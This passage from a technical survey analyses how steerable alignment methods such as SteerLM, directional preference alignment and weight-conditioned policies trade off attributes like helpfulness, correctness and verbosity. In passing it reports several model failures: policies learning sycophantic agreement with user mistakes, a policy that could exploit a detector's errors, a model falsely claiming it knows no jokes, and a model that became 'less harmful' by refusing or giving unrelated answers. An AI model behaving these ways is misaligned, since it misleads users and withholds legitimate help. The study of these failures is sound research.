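or zero if that is negative, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors, and they have not tested whether the minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty would.

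### When the weights must sum to one

So far each weight has been free to change by itself, but many methods don't allow this. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, and He and colleagues both define a user's preferences as non-negative weights that sum to one. In Lee, Cho and Park's method, the policy receives an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and a user can't ask for more harmlessness without asking for less helpfulness.

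There is a reason for the restriction. The optimal policy depends only on w/β, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. Fixing the sum separates the balance between attributes from the overall strength of optimisation. With two attributes, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount gives

dE_w[t] / dw₁ = (Cov_w(t, r₁) − Cov_w(t, r₂)) / β.

In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.85, moving 0.1 of weight from the second attribute to the first raises the first score by 0.015 and lowers the second by 0.015. Raising the first weight by 0.1 without lowering the second raises the scores by 0.1 and 0.085. The more positively correlated two scores are, the less effect a normalised setting has, so a user could reasonably conclude that the setting is broken.

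Raising an attribute's weight can even lower that attribute's score. Suppose the second score has twice the standard deviation of the first, with the correlation still at 0.85. If the first score has a variance of 1, its covariance with the second is 1.7, so moving 0.1 of weight from the second attribute to the first changes the first score by 0.1 × (1 − 1.7) = −0.07. The first score loses more from the second attribute's lower weight than it gains from its own higher weight. The second score falls by 0.23. The first score minus the second can't fall. With two attributes, scaling the scores to equal variance before summing them prevents the reversal, because their covariance then can't exceed that variance.

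When the weights form a preference direction, meaning their squares sum to one, raising one weight can lower the average of its own score, even if the scores share a common scale. In the earlier example of two scores with equal variances, if both average zero under the reference policy, the optimal policy's average scores at ⟨0.8, 0.6⟩ are 1.31 and 1.28. Raising the first weight to 0.9 lowers the second weight to about 0.44 and the averages to 1.27 and 1.20. The first score's average peaks when its weight is about 0.76 and falls as the weight rises further.

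With three or more attributes, the effect also depends on which other weights decrease. If they all shrink proportionally, the effect on t is its covariance with r₁ minus its covariance with the weighted average of the other scores. Taking the same weight entirely from brevity would generally have a different effect, even though the user made the same request for more of the first attribute.

The formula can quantify the concern about sycophancy from the first section. With the covariances used above (0.10 with helpfulness and −0.05 with correctness), moving 0.1 of weight from helpfulness to correctness reduces acceptance of false claims by about 1.5 percentage points. One point comes from the lower helpfulness weight and half a point from the higher correctness weight.

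### From the formula to trained models

Covariances shift as the policy changes. Lu and Jiang note that a covariance can even change sign during training, so an attribute that improves at first can later get worse. Shapira and colleagues show how a few responses with very high rewards can make a large weight change have the opposite effect to a small one. In an invented example, half of a policy's responses agree with the user's mistake. Of these, 95% score 0 for helpfulness and 5% score 4, while every correcting response scores 0.5. Agreeing responses have the lower average, 0.2, so with β = 1, raising the helpfulness weight by 0.1 reduces agreement from 50% to 49.4%. Raising it by 1 makes the rare high scorers about 55 times more likely relative to responses that score 0, and agreement rises to 69%. By the penalty formula above, a penalty of 0.80 points on every agreeing response would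 bring the rate back to 50%.

The HelpSteer correlations only illustrate the formula, because they pool responses to thousands of different prompts. Responses to easy prompts tend to be both helpful and correct, which raises the pooled correlation. A weight change can't use this effect, because the policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it is given. *Exponential Families for Conditional Random Fields* (2012) also separates inputs, with a different log Z for each.

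Correlations within prompts could be much lower than the pooled figure. If differences between prompts accounted for half the variance of each score, and the prompts' averages on the two scores were perfectly correlated, a pooled correlation of 0.85 would leave a correlation of 0.70 within prompts. The cost factor for a compensated change would then be about 2 instead of 3.6. Correlations within prompts could also be higher than the pooled figure. They can be measured without any training by sampling many responses to each prompt from the policy in question and scoring them. The HelpSteer figures can't replace this measurement, because they describe human ratings of other models' responses.

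Even accurate covariances are only averages over prompts. Helpfulness and correctness might be strongly correlated on factual questions and barely correlated on requests for a poem. A pair of compensating weights could keep the average correctness score unchanged while lowering correctness on one kind of prompt and raising it on the other.

A trained policy can differ from the optimal one. Lu and Jiang measured within-prompt covariances while training small models on weighted sums of rewards. In one experiment, on following precise instructions, the covariance between helpfulness and the weighted sum was close to zero on average and negative on 42% of prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04 over training on a scale from 0 to 1, while adherence to the instructions rose by 0.19. These results fit the formula, although the drop in helpfulness was hardly larger than the variation between runs.

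Other results from the same study fit the law less well. When Lu and Jiang trained a model on accuracy, clarity and conciseness in mathematics, the covariance between accuracy and the total was almost never negative, yet accuracy rose to 0.50 and then fell to 0.36. When they trained on accuracy alone, it ended at about 0.54, so most of the fall came from combining the objectives. In a summarisation task, coverage of the source text dropped from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, even though covariances were negative on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the law being local, since it describes one update and training consists of many. Results also depended on the starting model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, nearly every method they tried traded accuracy for gains on the other two objectives, but on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of ten methods improved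 all three.

A policy that reads its attribute weights from the prompt has another source of error, because a single model has to learn the right behaviour for every combination of weights. Lee and colleagues found that the outcome depends on which combinations the model is trained on. Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same training collapsed the range of trade-offs the model could produce, and training mostly on lopsided weights restored it.

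## Attribute labels in the prompt: SteerLM

A SteerLM user who wants more humour raises the humour label in the prompt and leaves the other labels unchanged. If the responses match their labels, only humour should change. In theory, this comes closer to isolating one attribute than a weighted sum of correlated scores can, but hardly any published tests check whether it does in practice.

### The four training steps

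Dong and colleagues built the first version of SteerLM in 2023 from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human ratings on 13 attributes. They kept seven: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the numbers as a line of text that begins, for example, "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

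The first step trains an attribute prediction model, a language model that reads a prompt x and a response y and writes the label line v. Its loss is

L₁ = −E Σ_t log P_θ(v_t | x, y, v_<t),

where v_t is the next piece of the line and v_<t is everything before it. Because the model sees the earlier labels when it predicts the later ones, it can learn that violent responses are usually toxic too.

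In the second step, this model relabels the training data, choosing the most probable value for each label in turn. It replaces the human ratings in Open Assistant and labels 348,600 previously unlabeled conversations from an Anthropic dataset. Relabeling makes the ratings more consistent, because some human raters are stricter than others and a single model applies one standard to everything. On a benchmark of 80 questions with GPT-4 as the judge, switching from human to predicted labels raised SteerLM's score from 98.1% of ChatGPT 3.5's to 102.7%. The drawback is that the policy also learns the predictor's mistakes. For example, if the predictor rates responses as more helpful when they agree with the user, the policy learns to agree with the user when the prompt contains "helpfulness:9".

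The third step fine-tunes a second language model on the relabelled data, with the label line between the prompt and the response:

L₃ = −E Σ_t log P_φ(y_t | v, x, y_<t).

Only the words of the response count towards this loss. The model imitates bad responses as well as good ones, but it learns to associate the bad ones with low labels, so a user who asks for quality 9 should not get them. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without labels gave 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's score, and adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%.

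The fourth step, bootstrapping, trains the model on its own samples. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of labels in the training data, kept those with quality 9, and drew from them at random to generate new responses. They scored these responses with the attribute prediction model, then fine-tuned on them with the same loss as in the third step, using the predicted scores as labels. If a request for humour 9 produced a response that the predictor scored at 3, the model learned it as an example of humour 3. The gain was small, from 103.7% to 104.2%, so Wang and colleagues left this step out when they used SteerLM for HelpSteer.

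### Why a model can ignore its labels

The third step doesn't check whether the model's own responses match their labels. The loss only measures how well the model predicts the next word of a stored response, and after a sentence or two the response's tone and quality are usually obvious without the label.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this in terms of information. Let C be the preceding text, Y the text to come and F the label. The most that a model can gain from reading the label is

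I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F),

the lowest achievable loss without the label minus the lowest achievable loss with it. If the preceding text already gives the label away, the difference is close to zero and training provides little reason to use the label. Castillo and colleagues, who train a model from scratch with a separate input for labels, deliberately make the preceding text less informative. They divide documents into segments and, at 15% of the boundaries, attach the continuation of a different document.

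Wang and colleagues took another route in the HelpSteer2 paper. They noted that the original method does not explicitly make responses follow their labels, and proposed SteerLM 2.0, which trains towards a definite target. For a label line a, Bayes' rule gives

P(y|a,x) ∝ P(a|x,y) · P(y|x).

P(y|x) is the probability of the response under an ordinary fine-tuned model, and P(a|x,y) is the probability that the labels fit the response. Suppose the ordinary model produces the plan for a day in Sydney 60% of the time and the plan for Canberra 40% of the time. If the predictor assigns correctness 4 a probability of 2% for the Sydney plan and 70% for the Canberra plan, multiplying the two probabilities for each plan gives 0.012 for Sydney and 0.28 for Canberra. A user who asks for correctness 4 should therefore get the Canberra plan 96% of the time. If the probabilities for correctness 1 are 60%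 for Sydney and 2% for Canberra, a user who asks for correctness 1 should get the Sydney plan 98% of the time.

This is the optimal policy from the previous section with log P(a|x,y) as the reward and β = 1. A positive attribute weight always favours a higher score, whereas the reward for a label of 2 is highest for responses likely to be rated 2 and decreases for responses likely to be rated higher or lower.

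HelpSteer2's reward model returns scores, so Wang and colleagues convert each score into probabilities for the five levels. They divide the score by 4 to get a number s between 0 and 1, then use a Beta distribution with parameters 24s and 24(1 − s). For a score of 3, the standard deviation is about 0.35 points.

Training starts with ten responses per prompt from the original SteerLM model, Q′. Each response gets two weights:

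w_i = P(a|x,y_i) · P(y_i|x) / Q′(y_i|a,x) and b_i = Q(y_i|a,x) / Q′(y_i|a,x),

where Q is the model in training. After rescaling each set of weights to sum to one, the update moves Q in the direction

Σ_i (w′_i − b′_i) ∇ log Q(y_i|a,x).

A response therefore gains probability if its share of the probability among the ten responses is larger under the target than under the current model. NVIDIA's developer guide *SteerLM 2.0* gives the data format, in which every sampled response comes with the three log-probabilities needed for w_i. The procedure trains on responses that a SteerLM model produced, which the original loss did only after bootstrapping. However, it can only use those responses, so if none of the ten fits the labels, the model still learns from the closest ones because the weights sum to one.

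Two rounds of this training raised the score on MT Bench, a test of helpfulness judged by GPT-4, from 8.17 to 8.28, while TruthfulQA stayed at about 0.59. But Wang and colleagues sampled responses for only one combination of labels (4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, 2 for complexity and verbosity) and did not report what happens when a user changes a label, so it is unclear whether SteerLM 2.0 follows its labels better than the original.

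Their choice of 2 for complexity and verbosity also shows that a label's meaning depends on the dataset. The first HelpSteer model used 4 for both, but Wang and colleagues got better results with lower values because the newer dataset's responses were longer and more complex.

### What moving one label compares

Suppose a user changes label j from 1 to 4 and leaves the other labels, a_−j, alone. For a policy that matches the target exactly, the effect on any behaviour t is

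E[t | x, a_j = 4, a_−j] − E[t | x, a_j = 1, a_−j].

This compares two groups of responses to the same prompt, with different ratings for attribute j and the same ratings for every other attribute. If t is one of the other labelled attributes, the difference is zero, as isolation requires, apart from errors in the predictor.

A trait without a label is not protected in this way. Raising the helpfulness label while holding the correctness label fixed is the same comparison as the compensated change in the previous section's example. If the relationships are linear, raising helpfulness by 0.1 therefore also has the side effect of increasing acceptance of false claims by about five percentage points. Among equally correct responses, a higher helpfulness rating must come from something else, possibly agreement with the user.

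Without a correctness label, the same move would increase acceptance by only one point. In this example, the extra label protects correctness but makes the side effect on sycophancy five times as large. Adding a label for agreement would fix that side effect, but not side effects on other unlabeled attributes.

The comparison also needs responses whose attribute ratings differ, but HelpSteer2's ratings for helpfulness and correctness are so similar that responses with 4 for one and 1 for the other must be very rare. Some of those will be rating errors, and others will be unusual in ways unrelated to either attribute. A model trained on HelpSteer2 would have to learn what "helpfulness 4, correctness 1" means from these responses.

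### Combinations that no response can satisfy

Some combinations are impossible. For example, the *Romeo and Juliet* summary mentioned in the first section can't be both extremely helpful and extremely short, because a summary that covers the plot needs some length.

The prompt determines which combinations of attribute values are possible. HelpSteer's raters judged verbosity against what the user would expect, so a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question can be both as helpful and as brief as possible. This is harder to achieve with a summary. The rating guidelines include a prompt that asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and two good summaries of that length get 4 for helpfulness but 2 for verbosity. A user who writes "helpfulness:4, verbosity:0" cannot tell which prompts allow that combination.

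Bayes' rule still gives an answer for impossible combinations of labels. In this invented example, three summaries of the play are equally probable before conditioning on the labels, and the predictor treats the two attributes separately.

| Summary | Chance of helpfulness 4 | Chance of verbosity 0 | Product | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 4% |
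| One paragraph | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 53% |
| One sentence | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.0080 | 43% |

If the predictor gave the single sentence a 0.001 probability of helpfulness 4 instead of 0.01, the paragraph's share would rise to 87%. A few thousand ratings are too few to tell which probability is right, but the choice between a sentence and a paragraph depends on it.

The original SteerLM has no such formula, so its response to an unfamiliar combination of labels depends on how the network generalises. Bootstrapping uses only combinations that occur in the data, but users can request any combination. Even the default settings can be unusual. The first HelpSteer model ran with all five HelpSteer labels set to 4, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the dataset's average for verbosity and 3.1 above its average for complexity.

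### The steering tests

Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity label on the opening turns of 100 conversations from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful responses. They picked the conversations at random from those with the most inappropriate responses, and scored SteerLM's responses with the Perspective API, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. SteerLM's average score was 0.063 with the label set to 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 0.066.

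Raising the toxicity label increased toxicity only slightly, and more than half of the increase came between 0 and 3. The other labels may partly explain this. If they stayed at their defaults, the last setting combined toxicity 9 with quality 9, violence 0 and inappropriateness 0, and probably few responses in the training data fit that description.

Two prompts tested the humour label. When asked to tell a joke, the model told one with the label at 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at low settings. At 6 it added a quip about brushing your teeth, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!"

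Dong and colleagues present the missing joke as useful for a chatbot that has to stay formal, but it is also an off-target effect, because the user asked for a joke and got no help. The excuse was also false, since the same model told a joke with humour set to 9. The flirtatious answer about the day seems to have replaced the list, which would also make it less helpful. Two prompts are too few to show how common such effects are.

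In the HelpSteer experiments, raising the complexity label increased the reading level of responses from a US school grade of 8.489 to 9.104. That is a small change for a scale meant to run from children's language to the professional language of a lawyer or scientist. However, the grade formula uses only the length of words and sentences, so it could miss part of the difference. At low complexity, the model described gravity as a force that pulls things together, and at high complexity it mentioned the curvature of spacetime. The verbosity label had a much stronger effect, increasing the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters.

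Neither team reported an off-target measure for any of these sweeps. Wang and colleagues could easily have done so, because the same paper uses separate tests for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They reported only the reading grade for the complexity sweep and only the length for the verbosity sweep.

Other settings may also affect the reading grade. With all the HelpSteer labels at 4, the model's reading grade was 8.658, compared with 9.104 at the top of the complexity sweep. If complexity was at 4 in both cases, something else caused the 0.45 difference, which is nearly three quarters of the effect of the whole sweep. The other labels may have had different values, or the test prompts may have been different.

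### Removing one label at a time

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a response matrix. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B with all of the labels, then trained it again five times, leaving out a different HelpSteer label each time. They ran every model through the same five tests, each a proxy for one HelpSteer label. They used MT Bench for helpfulness and TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers among several options, for correctness. For coherence they used perplexity, which measures how badly another language model predicts the text, so lower values count as more coherent. They used reading grade for complexity and length for verbosity.

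The table shows how each result changed when a label was missing.

| Measured behaviour | No helpfulness label | No correctness label | No coherence label | No complexity label | No verbosity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (7.54 with all labels) | −0.37 | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| TruthfulQA (0.5613) | +0.0141 | −0.0139 | −0.0232 | −0.0239 | −0.0396 |
| Perplexity (2.876) | +0.190 | +0.138 | +0.097 | −0.004 | +0.842 |
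| Reading grade (8.658) | −0.087 | +0.333 | −0.393 | −0.639 | −0.325 |
| Length in characters (1,193) | −107 | −17 | −23 | −50 | −171 |

Removing any label worsened the test for its own attribute, and Wang and colleagues conclude that SteerLM can use each attribute effectively. But only the complexity and verbosity labels affected their own test more than any other label did. TruthfulQA, the test of correctness, fell from 0.5613 to 0.5217 without the verbosity label but only to 0.5474 without the correctness label. Perplexity, the test of coherence, rose to 3.718 without the verbosity label but only to 2.973 without the coherence label. Removing the helpfulness label had the smallest effect of the five on the test of helpfulness.

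Helpfulness and correctness ratings are so similar that a model without the correctness label can get most of the same information from "helpfulness:4". The weak effect of the correctness label therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored it. Removing a label shows only what it adds to the other labels, which can be little even if lowering its value would have a large effect.

When the helpfulness label was missing, the TruthfulQA score rose by 0.0141 to 0.5754. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training for helpfulness can hold back correctness, and they extend the point to RLHF in general. Such a small difference is weak evidence for so broad a claim. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and if each were marked right or wrong, the standard error of a single score would be about 0.017. Comparing models on the same questions is more precise, but the table shows only one trained model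 per column, without error bars, so a second training run with the same labels might have differed by as much.

The large effect of the verbosity label on TruthfulQA is also hard to interpret because the test uses ready-made answers. The label could change the probabilities of those answers without changing the accuracy of the model's own responses. The jump in perplexity could come from a few very short responses, which tend to be harder to predict.

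Response length provides the clearest evidence that the labels don't act in isolation. A model trained on the same conversations without labels wrote 604 characters on average, compared with 1,193 for the fully labelled model. Without the verbosity label, the average was still 1,022. About 70% of the extra length remained, so high values for the other labels must also have made responses longer.

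All of this concerns models trained without a label, whereas a user changes a label's value in a finished model. The table would be a true response matrix only if Wang and colleagues had trained one model and run all five tests at several values of each label.

### Label-conditioned models from other teams

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) compared numerical labels with ordinary words. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted a small model's responses into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". The paper's own method, ALT, put the category's name in the prompt, while its version of SteerLM gave the same information as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". Both models then went through 20 rounds of generating responses, labelling them and training on the result.

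Training with words increased the number of harmless and very helpful responses by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. Training with numbers also made harmful responses less common, but the share of helpful ones was no higher than the starting model's. According to Abadal Lloret and colleagues, the model trained with numbers became less harmful by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer or giving unrelated replies. When asked how to prank a sister with a shampoo bottle, it repeated several times that the sister was not a person living in the world. Its perplexity also became very high, while ALT's stayed close to the starting model's.

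In the HelpSteer experiments, labels instead lowered perplexity, from 8.199 for the model without labels to 2.876 for SteerLM. The two experiments used models of very different sizes, with 2.8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Abadal Lloret and colleagues also trained repeatedly on the model's own samples, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, whereas Dong and colleagues trained mainly on existing conversations. Their result is therefore a warning about one way of using numerical labels, not a replication of SteerLM. Still, ALT used the same procedure and did not collapse, so the numbers themselves seem to have been part of the problem. A language model has already learned roughly what "very helpful" means before this training starts, but it has to learn the meaning of "helpful:2" from scratch.

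The more recent comparison by Castillo and colleagues is consistent with this. They fine-tuned a model of about the same size, Pythia-2.8B, on conversations whose responses carried a particular theme. One version got the theme as a plain instruction and the other as a SteerLM-style list of features with levels. They tested both on 100 unfamiliar themes, and an AI judge scored each response on how well it expressed the theme, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The version with the list expressed the themes less strongly than the version with the plain instruction. The judge's other two scores measure off-target effects, which the original SteerLM tests did not, but they cover only general quality.

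Castillo and colleagues' training data also contain off-target changes. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the themed responses, with instructions not to change the answer to any question that had a single correct answer. Of 341,960 such responses, 14.6% contradicted the answer the same model had given without a theme. Castillo and colleagues removed these, though two unthemed responses to the same question would sometimes disagree as well. They could not remove the difference in length. Themed responses had a median of 1,167 characters, compared with 338 for unthemed ones, so a model trained on them could learn to write more whenever any theme is present. Their test would have hidden most of this effect, because it cut every response off at 128 tokens, or roughly 500 characters.

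## Weights in the prompt: directional preference alignment and its successors

Wang, who also led the work on ArmoRM, and colleagues introduced directional preference alignment in 2024 to train a single policy that takes a preference direction in its prompt. The direction sets an exchange rate between attributes, whereas a SteerLM label specifies the level of an attribute. For example, ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ for helpfulness and verbosity means that cutting one point of verbosity is worth losing up to 0.75 points of helpfulness. The policy follows the direction, but a direction can't specify that helpfulness should stay the same.

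### Training a policy to read a direction

The method needs a reward model that scores attributes separately. Wang and colleagues trained one with ten outputs, starting from the language model Mistral-7B and using two datasets. HelpSteer has human ratings of its five attributes. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts, which GPT-4 rated for honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following, helpfulness and overall quality. All ten scores run from 0 to 100.

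The experiment turned these ten outputs into two scores. The first, r₁, is called helpfulness and is the average of the instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness scores from UltraFeedback. The second, r₂, is HelpSteer's verbosity score. The reward for a direction v is

v·r = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂, with v₁² + v₂² = 1.

A typical round of training has four steps:

1. Draw five directions for each prompt and write each one into the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's message.
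2. Generate 16 responses for each direction with the current policy.
3. Keep the response with the highest v·r and discard the other 15.
4. Fine-tune on the responses that remain, with their directions still in the system prompt.

Without being given any scores, the policy learns that text after ⟨1, 0⟩ tends to be thorough and text after ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ tends to be shorter, because selection produced this pattern in the training data.

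Wang and colleagues ran four rounds. The starting model had not been trained on directions, so for the first round they trained a SteerLM model on half of the UltraFeedback prompts and used it to generate 80 responses to each prompt in the other half, under varied labels. Each round restarted from the same initial model and switched to the other half of the prompts, so the policy generating the responses had not been trained on those prompts. About 15% of the fine-tuning data consisted of original UltraFeedback responses, which help a model keep its other abilities.

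The number of candidates determines how strongly selection favors high-reward responses, a role the KL penalty plays in the theory above. With two attributes and a weight vector of fixed length, the user adjusts only the vector's angle.

### The price of a shorter response

Suppose response A scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and response B scores 70 and 40. With weights of ⟨1, 0⟩ on helpfulness and verbosity, A scores higher, 80 to 70. With the "less verbose" weights ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, A gets 64 − 42 = 22 and B gets 56 − 24 = 32, so B goes into the training data. Choosing B over A lowers verbosity by 30 points and helpfulness by 10.

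Adding a better candidate does not necessarily prevent the loss of helpfulness. Consider a response C that scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity. A user who wanted only verbosity to change would pick C, since it is as helpful as A and less verbose. But at ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ C gets 64 − 36 = 28, and B still wins because these weights count a further 20-point drop in verbosity for more than 10 points of helpfulness.

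The same thing happens with any fixed set of candidates. If a steeper penalty on verbosity changes the winner, the new winner must be less verbose, or the change would not have favoured it. It must also be less helpful, or it would have won before. Ties aside, raising the penalty either leaves the selected response unchanged or lowers its helpfulness. A trained policy need not follow this rule exactly, because each direction produces its own candidates and the policy generalises across prompts. Still, its training examples are selected by a method that can't adjust verbosity independently of helpfulness.

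### What the 2024 experiment measured

To test the result, Wang and colleagues generated responses to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts under ten directions and plotted the average helpfulness and verbosity scores for each. From the first round onwards, the resulting front lay outside the results for SteerLM, the starting model, and Zephyr-β, which was trained from the same starting point with direct preference optimisation. Each further round pushed the front outwards, and together these results are good evidence of controllability.

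The experiment could not have shown isolation because it varied only one angle between two scores. It shows how much helpfulness a user gives up for brevity, but nothing about any third attribute. The helpfulness score is an average of four ratings, so a 10-point fall could mean a 10-point fall in all four or a 40-point fall in truthfulness alone. The average could also stay the same if a gain in instruction-following offset a loss of truthfulness. The reward model already produced those four scores separately, along with five others that never entered the reward, including HelpSteer's correctness score. Averaging each of its ten scores over the same responses would have given most of what a response matrix needs.

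The training directions also covered only part of the possible range. Wang and colleagues saw no need to reward verbosity, because training for helpfulness already has the off-target effect of making responses longer. They therefore drew the angle uniformly between ⟨1, 0⟩ and ⟨0.71, −0.71⟩. That range is reasonable for a chatbot, but a student who wants more detail and writes ⟨0.8, 0.6⟩ gives the policy a positive verbosity weight, which it was never trained on.

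Another weakness is that the same reward model selected the training data and scored the results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4-turbo compares responses to 805 prompts with reference answers, the new policy beat SteerLM but was only competitive with Zephyr-β, although it had clearly beaten Zephyr-β on the reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences, and that fitting one does not guarantee good results with the other. The measured loss of helpfulness in shorter responses could also depend on which model does the scoring.

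None of these scores measures whether a response agrees with a user's mistakes. If a user asks for a plan for a day in Australia's capital but has the wrong city in mind, a policy that shortens its answer might cut a restaurant or the sentence explaining that the capital is Canberra.

### Directions compared with labels

The main argument for directions over SteerLM's labels is that every direction can be followed. This is correct, but partly because a direction can't express a request to keep one attribute fixed. With SteerLM, a user can lower the verbosity label, leave the helpfulness label at 4, and rate the response to see whether the request failed. The direction ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ doesn't specify a level of helpfulness, so there is no target to check the response against.

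The experimental comparison also seems to have put SteerLM at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues chose five verbosity values and paired each with the highest helpfulness score that accompanied it in UltraFeedback. If that means the highest across the whole dataset, responses to most prompts could not have reached it, and SteerLM was given the kind of label that they say it handles badly. SteerLM was also trained to imitate existing responses, while directional preference alignment used responses picked as the best of many by the same reward model that scored the comparison.

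### Rewards-in-Context and Conditional Language Policy

Rewards-in-Context is one of two other methods from 2024 that are mainly of historical interest. The user supplies weights, which a mapping converts into a target score for each attribute. The prompt contains these scores rather than the weights, and the policy learns by imitation to write responses that match them. The method works more like SteerLM than like directional preference alignment.

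Later papers that use Rewards-in-Context as a baseline report erratic control. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, found that raising an attribute's weight sometimes lowered its score. In their test of harmlessness against humour, Rewards-in-Context scored very well at weights of 0.5 and 0.6, after which the curve turned back on itself. Lee and colleagues rescored its responses with reward models not used in training, and its Pareto front collapsed. Both teams were promoting rival methods, so some of this could reflect how they ran the baseline.

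Conditional Language Policy applies the user's weights to the model's parameters, by keeping several copies of some parameters and mixing the copies according to those weights. According to Lee and colleagues, Conditional Language Policy also found that policies which read weights from the prompt were particularly sensitive to the weights used in training, and were easier to steer when those weights covered a narrower range.

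Xu and colleagues also keep the weights out of the prompt. In their method, a small network g turns the list of weights w into a vector and adds it to the model's final hidden state, just before the model computes the probabilities of the next word:

h = h_base + g(w).

The added vector does not depend on the prompt or on the text so far. Changing the weights therefore shifts the log-odds between any two given words by the same amount at every position in every response. A higher harmlessness weight could make "sorry" more likely everywhere, but it could not directly do so only after dangerous requests. This seems an imprecise way to change one attribute and nothing else.

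The method, used with a 4-billion-parameter model, nevertheless produced the outermost fronts for harmlessness against helpfulness and for helpfulness against humour. Xu and colleagues had reward models for all three attributes but plotted them two at a time. They did not report how humour changed when weight moved between harmlessness and helpfulness.

### Weights that are also targets

*Multi-Objective Controllable Language Models*, the 2026 method of He and colleagues, returns to the prompt. Each reward has a marker followed by its weight, and the weights sum to one. Training uses reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, plus a penalty when the average rewards R̄ are too far from the weights themselves:

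penalty = max(0, MSE(R̄, w) − 0.1),

where MSE is the mean squared error. Comparing rewards with weights requires a common scale, so He and colleagues normalise each reward as (r − mean)/(2 × standard deviation) + 1, using running statistics from training.

This makes every weight a target as well. On the normalised scale, an average score counts as 1 and a score two standard deviations below average counts as 0, so a weight of 0.5 sets a target one standard deviation below average and a weight of 0 sets a target two below. An ordinary weighted sum ignores an attribute with zero weight, but here, whenever the penalty is active, training pushes that attribute down towards its low target. If a user puts all the weight on humour, part of the training signal for that setting rewards the policy for being less helpful.

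The penalty greatly improves controllability, which He and colleagues measure with Kendall's tau. This statistic compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the full method reached 0.96, compared with 0.56 without the penalty. The penalty alone reached only 0.02, so the weighted sum was needed too.

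The main experiments used Llama-2-7B and two objectives at a time, with eleven weight settings from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The new method's tau was 1.00 for both humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness, compared with 0.78 and 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context. Its tau stayed at 1.00 for weights between the training values. The new method also had the larger hypervolume, which is the size of the region of score combinations that at least one setting matches or beats. For humour with helpfulness, the hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context.

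A tau of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because He and colleagues ranked the settings by the angle of the pair of scores, measured from a reference point at (−2, −2), rather than by either score. Suppose that raising the humour weight leaves humour at 1 and lowers helpfulness from 2 to 1 to 0. The angle still changes in the right order, so tau is 1.00 even though the weight had no effect on humour. The published plots show that the real policies did better than this, but tau alone doesn't show whether a weight changed the intended attribute or only the other one.

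The test with three objectives comes closer to measuring isolation. It used eleven settings for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and correlated each weight with its own attribute's score. Arranged like a response matrix, with tau in place of the rate of change, the results look like this:

| Measured score | Harmlessness weight | Helpfulness weight | Humour weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.828 | not reported | not reported |
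| Helpfulness | not reported | 0.506 | not reported |
| Humour | not reported | not reported | 0.648 |

The diagonal averages 0.661, about twice the 0.333 of Rewards-in-Context but well below the perfect scores with two objectives. For helpfulness, a tau of 0.506 means that the policy ordered roughly three quarters of the comparisons correctly.

The existing responses are enough for a better test. For example, the settings (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give harmlessness a weight of 0.5 and differ only in whether the rest goes to helpfulness or humour. Any difference in harmlessness scores between them is therefore an off-target effect. Of the 55 pairs among the eleven settings, 17 keep one weight constant. Kendall's tau counts pairs with tied weights as neither concordant nor discordant, so the published statistic does not capture these off-target effects on the objective whose weight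 stayed the same.

He and colleagues also ran a test with six objectives, but in a game where an agent moves through a tree to collect nutrients, not in a language task.

### Training on the hardest weights

Lee and colleagues state the weights as percentages in plain language, followed by a short description of each objective. They worry that training on a fixed distribution of weights can sacrifice some settings to raise the average. For example, if 10% of settings are hard, a policy that loses one point on those and gains one point on the rest raises its average by 0.8 points. Which settings are hard can also change during training.

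Their October 2026 method therefore changes the distribution as training proceeds:

maximise over the policy, minimise over α: E[w·r], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

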